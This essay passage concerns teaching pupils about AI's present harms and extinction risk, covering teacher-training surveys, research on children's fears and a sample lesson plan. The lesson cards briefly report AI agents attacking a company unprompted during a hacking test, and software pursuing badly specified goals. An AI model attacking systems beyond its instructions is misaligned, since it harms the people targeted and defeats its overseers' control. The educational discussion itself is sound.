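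The best argument for teaching AI's present harms rather than extinction risk is that pupils can check them. They can find out in five minutes whether a chatbot invents sources, and use what they learned that evening. Neither they nor their teacher can test a forecast of extinction, so she would be passing on an opinion she has no good way to judge. Teaching about extinction also leaves less time for deepfakes, which a classmate could make of any of them this week.

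His distrust of executives is a weaker reason. The investigators who described the attack on Hugging Face don't work for an AI company, and many academic researchers also think the risk is serious. The attack happened, so a lesson about it wouldn't be speculation.

Heidi Sipe, who runs a school district in Oregon, told Klein that the district will keep discussing AI's potential dangers in ways that suit pupils' ages. Matthew Callison, an administrator in a district near Pittsburgh, wants pupils to think through AI's implications with "caring adults". Neither proposed a lesson on extinction. Bernard and McNall come closest to arguing that schools can't avoid the subject. They write that children see the news on their phones, and that a 10-year-old can't tell a disagreement within the AI industry from the end of the world. If they are right, children whose schools don't discuss the subject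 will get their explanations from the videos they watch.

Bernard and McNall give no figures on how many children have seen such news or how many it has frightened. McNall founded a company that sells programmes on character and emotions to schools, so she benefits if schools think their pupils need help. But Coxon's posts spread so widely that some teenagers surely saw them.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Reich objects to spending lesson time on severe risk, while Bernard and McNall mostly want adults to answer children who are already worried, which takes a few minutes and doesn't require a planned lesson. A planned lesson needs a further reason. One reason for 15-year-olds is that they will be able to vote in about three years, and governments are already arguing about how to control AI.

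Schools may also have legal duties. In England, the Education Act 1996 forbids schools to promote partisan political views and requires them to present opposing views on political issues in a balanced way. A lesson on whether governments should ban superintelligence would probably count as political, so a teacher there couldn't show a campaign group's video without also presenting opposing views.

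### What teachers are trained to do

Training on AI has spread quickly among American teachers. *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?* (Heubeck, 2026) reports that the share with no training fell from almost 60% in October 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and 42% in early 2026. Only 9% said their training was ongoing.

Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), which questioned 545 teachers in April and May, found that 44% worked at schools that offer training on AI, while 78% thought schools should teach pupils to use AI responsibly. Pupils don't seem to be getting much of this teaching. In a survey by the research organisation RAND, reported in AP's *LOCALIZE IT*, 80% of students said their teachers had not explicitly taught them how to use AI for schoolwork.

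Teachers often lack instructions as well as training. Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* describes a Gallup survey, conducted in February and March 2026, of 2,069 public school teachers. Only 18% had formal guidance from their school on using AI in their own work, and 34% had no guidance at all. In the Ipsos survey, 52% said their school had given no guidance or they weren't sure what it was.

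In 2024, 75% of teachers in OECD countries who didn't use AI said they lacked the knowledge and skills to do so, according to Education International's *Using Artificial Intelligence*. In France the figure was 79%, the OECD reports. When *Education Week* surveyed 651 American teachers early in 2026, 37% were only slightly eager or not at all eager to learn about bringing AI into their teaching.

Much of the training is about saving time. A Connecticut principal told Heubeck that his school began by showing teachers how AI could help with lesson plans, schedules and emails to parents, and that moving on to its use in teaching had been harder. Utah covers more. Its AI specialist has led training for over 7,000 teachers, almost a third of those in the state's public schools. It begins with how AI works, bias, invented facts, ethics and privacy, and teachers can then take further sessions on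 particular tools, the Associated Press reports. At a May workshop run by the American Federation of Teachers' academy, teachers liked using AI to plan lessons but feared that it would weaken pupils' thinking, according to Shen (2026), in *Will AI Help or Overwhelm Students?*

None of these surveys asked teachers whether they could explain how software might act against people's wishes, or what they would tell a frightened pupil. A teacher who has learned to write quizzes with a chatbot may be no better prepared for that conversation than one with no training.

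### What a bad map teaches

Amanda Bickerstaff runs AI for Education, an organisation that trains schools. In August 2026, she asked an AI tool to create a world map in front of teachers and principals in Charleston, South Carolina. The map labelled Mali "Mail", Egypt "Sopth" and Libya "Africa", and the audience gasped and laughed. Bickerstaff had chosen the task to make a point, though she hadn't planted the mistakes, and she recommended it to anyone who wants children "not to over trust these tools".

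The map demonstrates that point well because pupils can see its mistakes without any expertise. Charleston's new course for pupils also covers less obvious errors, such as studies that a chatbot has made up but describes with complete confidence. But the map's audience was adults, and nobody has reported what pupils conclude from it.

Students who see a chatbot make a few mistakes may underrate it. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. In one experiment, about two-thirds of those who hadn't seen the model at work chose it, compared with about a quarter of those who had watched it make forecasts, including some wrong ones. The model was still more accurate than the people. The participants were adults judging a forecasting program, so the result may not hold for teenagers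 and chatbots.

The map is especially likely to mislead because AI's abilities are uneven. Image generators often treat lettering as part of the picture, so a misspelt country name shows little about whether AI can explain that country's history or write a computer program. A pupil who has laughed at "Sopth" and then hears that AI agents broke into a company's computers may decide that the story is exaggerated. If next year's tool draws a perfect map, a class that learned to distrust AI because of its spelling will also lose its reason for caution. And weak systems can still be dangerous, since an unreliable program that controls a hospital's drug orders could harm patients through its mistakes.

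A teacher could avoid this by showing two tasks instead of one. She might try both beforehand, then ask the AI in class for the map and a short working program, getting pupils to predict each result before they see it. Then she could ask pupils what they would have believed about AI if they had seen only the first task, or only the second.

Pupils can also learn about AI's limits by training a system themselves. *Teaching Middle and High School Students How AI Works* (Hartley, 2026) describes a unit in which pupils label pictures as "fish" or "not fish" to train a program that clears rubbish from the sea. They then have to add other sea creatures to the training data, because a program trained to recognise only fish could treat a crab as rubbish. Hartley doesn't connect this with severe risk, but a teacher easily could. The program throws out the crab because what pupils taught it differs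 from what they meant, not because it is stupid or hostile. The usual argument about losing control of AI begins with the same problem.

### Age, fear and having something to do

There is little or no controlled research on how lessons about AI and extinction affect pupils. The closest evidence is about nuclear war and climate change.

Americans had a similar argument in 1983, when the country's largest teachers' union helped publish a unit on nuclear war for pupils in their early teens. President Reagan accused it of frightening and brainwashing children. Supporters replied that children were already frightened. Between 1978 and 1980, the psychiatrists William Beardslee and John Mack had given questionnaires to about 1,100 pupils, many of whom wrote that the bomb affected how they thought about their future. But the pupils weren't a random sample, and the questions were about nuclear weapons,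 which encouraged such answers. John Goldenring and Ronald Doctor later gave about 900 Californian teenagers a list of 20 possible worries that included nuclear war. It was still among their biggest worries, although they worried more about a parent dying.

When *The Day After* was shown on television, Joanne Cantor and colleagues telephoned parents the next night to ask how the film had affected their families. Children under 12 had been much less disturbed than teenagers, and parents had been the most disturbed. The researchers had predicted this, because the frightening part of the film was the idea of a destroyed world, which young children don't fully grasp. Parents may have missed some of their children's fears. Even so, the study counts against Bernard and McNall's assumption that a 10-year-old is especially likely to take in the threat of human extinction. It also suggests that pupils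 old enough to discuss extinction are old enough to be upset by it.

Many young people feel such distress about climate change. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues published an online survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Fifty-nine percent were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it affected their daily lives. More than half agreed that "humanity is doomed", a phrase the researchers had supplied. The survey can't show whether lessons caused or relieved any of this worry.

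The psychologist Maria Ojala surveyed 293 Swedish 12-year-olds about how they cope with climate change. Those who coped by thinking about what they could do were more engaged with the environment but also tended to feel worse in general. The tendency to feel worse was weaker among those who also found reasons for hope, for example by trusting that scientists and other people were working on the problem. Telling a child to save the planet may therefore add to her distress if she thinks she has to do it alone. In North Carolina, Kathryn Stevenson and Nils Peterson surveyed nearly 1,500 pupils aged roughly 11 to 14. Pupils who felt more concern or hope tended to do more for the environment, while those who felt more despair tended to do less.

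These are correlations. Cheerful children may find it easier both to hope and to act, in which case teaching hope wouldn't change much. A child can also do something about climate change, such as cycling to school or eating less meat, but nothing comparable would reduce the risk of an AI takeover. A teacher who invents an equivalent, such as using chatbots less, would give pupils false comfort.

How a teacher responds to worry may matter too. In another of Ojala's surveys, of about 600 Swedish upper secondary pupils, those with constructive hope were more likely to say that their teachers took negative feelings seriously and also talked about solutions. Pupils whose hope rested on playing down the problem were more likely to say that their teachers dismissed such feelings. This fits Bernard and McNall's warning that telling a child "Don't worry about it" teaches her to take her worry elsewhere.

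One suggestion is to ask a worried child, "What have you heard, and what part is bothering you?", because the real fear is often smaller than the headline. This is sensible, and it also keeps the adult from introducing a fear the child didn't have. The claim that naming a feeling calms a child faster than reassurance does is less convincing. The best-known experiment on naming emotions, published in 2007, had 30 adults label the expressions on photographed faces while in a brain scanner, so it didn't test whether children become calmer by naming their own feelings. Whole-class lessons on feelings can also make pupils feel worse. An eight-week course in managing emotions, tested on about 1,000 Australian pupils in their early teens, left them slightly more anxious and depressed than pupils who had their usual lessons, though most of the difference later faded.

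Bernard and McNall also suggest telling worried children that the experts are "slowing down and adding more safety checks right now". When they wrote this, some company leaders had called for a slowdown, which isn't the same as slowing down. A child who finds this out may trust the adult less. A teacher could say instead, "Some people who build AI are worried, and others think they're wrong. Lots of adults are working on making it safer, and it isn't your job to fix it."

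### Discussing a question that experts haven't settled

Research on teaching controversial issues is more encouraging about how well teenagers can handle disagreement. From 2005 to 2009, Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy followed 1,001 pupils of 35 teachers at high schools in three Midwestern states. Pupils in classes with frequent, well-prepared discussion were more interested in politics and more willing to listen to people they disagreed with than pupils taught mostly by lecture. Most pupils didn't mind teachers giving their own opinions but disliked being pushed towards them. Hess and McAvoy didn't assign pupils to classes at random, and teachers who run good discussions may be better in other ways too.

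Hess and McAvoy distinguish open questions from those that evidence has settled. Evidence shows that people make sexual deepfakes of their classmates, so a teacher shouldn't stage a debate on whether this happens. But it is still an open question how likely AI is to cause extinction, and a teacher who presented either side as obviously right would misinform the class.

An ordinary debate may not be the best format, because it rewards pupils for defending a position whatever they hear. David and Roger Johnson of the University of Minnesota developed an alternative, *structured academic controversy*. Two pairs of pupils prepare opposite sides, present them, swap sides, and then drop their assigned positions to look for a conclusion all four can accept. In the Johnsons' own review of the experiments, pupils who used this method scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher on tests of learning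 than pupils who debated. That is a large effect, but probably an overestimate, since the Johnsons ran many of the experiments themselves.

### What visiting instructors learned

Students for High-Impact Charity (SHIC) taught ideas from effective altruism in schools from 2016 to 2019. Pupils learned to compare charities, and the full programme also covered global poverty, the treatment of animals, career choice and existential risks in general. SHIC's record is therefore better evidence of how pupils respond to visitors with an unfamiliar moral argument than of how they respond to warnings about AI.

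SHIC's first plans depended on volunteers. It recruited 11 university students to start groups in schools, but none managed to. It also helped pupils lead their own clubs, but most didn't finish the programme. In 2018 it switched to trained instructors, who mainly visited schools around Vancouver.

Bullock, Low and colleagues (2018) report that schools were more willing to host SHIC than it had expected, with 16 of the first 125 they contacted inviting them in, mostly after an email from a stranger. Before the longer workshops, 1 of the 325 pupils who named a charity chose one that SHIC considered effective. Afterwards 84 of 131 did, but the instructors had just told them about those charities. Agreement with many other statements moved slightly in the direction SHIC wanted, but pupils became no more likely to say they had a duty to take significant action to help people who are suffering,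 or that they planned to choose a career that would do as much good as possible. Bullock and colleagues could match only 168 pupils' answers from before and after, and warn that pupils could probably tell which answers SHIC hoped for.

By the end of 2018 the instructors had reached 2,580 people in 106 workshops. To find out whether any of them wanted more, SHIC then sent 508 invitations to advanced workshops (392 by a later count), and 17 pupils expressed interest. Five came to the first workshop, and two of those came to the second, held on a cold, wet Sunday morning. When SHIC emailed 388 pupils a survey three months after their workshops, only 37 started it. Bullock and Low explain in *A Q1 update and 2018 in review* that they suspended the visits because they had missed their most important target, which made SHIC harder to fund, and because they thought staff could do more good on other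 projects.

That target measured recruitment more than education. A history teacher wouldn't call her lessons on the Cold War a failure because only five pupils joined a peace group. SHIC's results are mostly unknown by a school's standards, because its surveys covered what pupils believed and intended, not how well they could reason about a hard question. But an organisation that hopes a single visit will turn pupils into campaigners on AI should expect very few of them to come back.

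Of 20 teachers who answered a survey about the workshops, 19 were satisfied, and one thought that parts were unnecessarily distressing. At one school, two teachers who hadn't filled in the survey said the material on existential risk was too alarmist for pupils of about 14. The instructors saw no sign of distress and thought the session had probably reassured people, because they had noticed that many pupils put the chance of human extinction much higher than specialists do. It may have, but visiting instructors who don't know a class can easily miss a quiet pupil who is upset.

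Some criticism was about motive. Someone on a forum for effective altruists proposed teaching the movement's ideas to children while their minds are easily shaped. A teacher who runs a school club on those ideas objected that parents would react very badly. Most SHIC workshops never used the words "effective altruism", partly because staff didn't want parents to think the group was recruiting. A parent who discovered the connection later would have had more reason to suspect recruitment. A visitor speaking about AI should tell the school who sent her and who pays her.

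SHIC's manager, Catherine Low, had better results when she was a teacher, running 16-hour courses for 41 older pupils at her school in New Zealand. The pupils redirected some of the school's fundraising and persuaded the cafeteria to stop serving meat on Mondays, and two continued to show interest after they left. She later attributed this to knowing the pupils and being there after the course ended. That is a good reason for the class's usual teacher to lead a lesson on a subject that might frighten someone, even if she uses a visitor's materials.

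### A 50-minute lesson on extinction risk

The following lesson plan for 15- to 16-year-olds is an untested illustration. The class considers whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement claims. These pupils are older than those for whom the two teachers found SHIC's material too alarming, but the idea of extinction can still upset people their age. The teacher should therefore tell parents and the school's counsellor in advance what the lesson will cover, and let any pupil do other work instead.

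She prepares a set of cards, with one argument on each.

| For making it a global priority | Against |
|---|---|
| In July 2026, AI agents attacked a real company although nobody had told them to. | They were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards, and nobody was killed. |
| In a survey published in 2026, about half of AI researchers put the chance of extinction, or of people permanently losing control, at 10% or more. | Only about one in ten of the researchers invited took part, and some famous scientists put the risk close to zero. |
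| Software can do harm while pursuing a goal that people described badly, even if it has no feelings. | People choose what to build, and can refuse to put AI in charge of anything important. |
| Nobody can undo an extinction, so governments should act before they are certain. | Governments have limited time, and AI is already harming people through deepfakes and biased decisions. |

1. **Opening question (5 minutes).** Pupils write down what they have heard about AI and whether any of it bothers them, then mark how far they agree with the statement on a scale from 1 to 5. They leave their names off unless they want to talk to the teacher later. Starting with what they have heard follows Bernard and McNall's advice, and private answers protect pupils who are frightened or who think the whole idea is silly.

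2. **Two examples (7 minutes).** The teacher shows the bad map and then something difficult that the same tool does well, so that pupils don't decide that AI is only ever weak. She also explains that "Is it likely?" and "Should it be a priority?" are different questions.

3. **Evidence for and against (20 minutes).** In groups of four, one pair takes the cards in favour and the other takes those against. They have five minutes to prepare and three minutes each to present. Then they swap sides and present again for three minutes each, without repeating what the other pair said. In the last three minutes they drop their sides and write down one thing they all accept and one they can't settle. This is a short version of the Johnsons' method. Swapping also means that no pupil has to defend extinction, or dismiss it, for the whole lesson.

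4. **Class discussion (11 minutes).** The teacher asks which card was hardest to answer, what evidence would change pupils' minds, and what governments would have to give up if they made this a priority. She corrects factual mistakes from either side. If pupils ask for her own view she can give it briefly near the end, along with the best argument against it, since Hess and McAvoy found that pupils mind pressure more than opinions.

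5. **Close (7 minutes).** The teacher describes some of what adults are already doing, such as testing AI systems, passing laws on safety plans and arguing over whether to slow down. She doesn't promise that it will work. Pupils who want to do something can write to a lawmaker with whatever view they have reached, including that the risk is exaggerated. Ojala's research is the reason for mentioning other people's efforts before suggesting any action. Pupils then mark the scale again and write one sentence explaining their answer, and the teacher says when she will be free to talk.

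The second set of marks records pupils' views at the end of the lesson and doesn't measure whether the lesson succeeded. A pupil who moves from 5 to 3 because she noticed how few researchers answered the survey has learned as much as one who moves the other way. If the lesson runs late, the teacher should cut the class discussion rather than the closing section, or some pupils will go home having heard only the frightening part.
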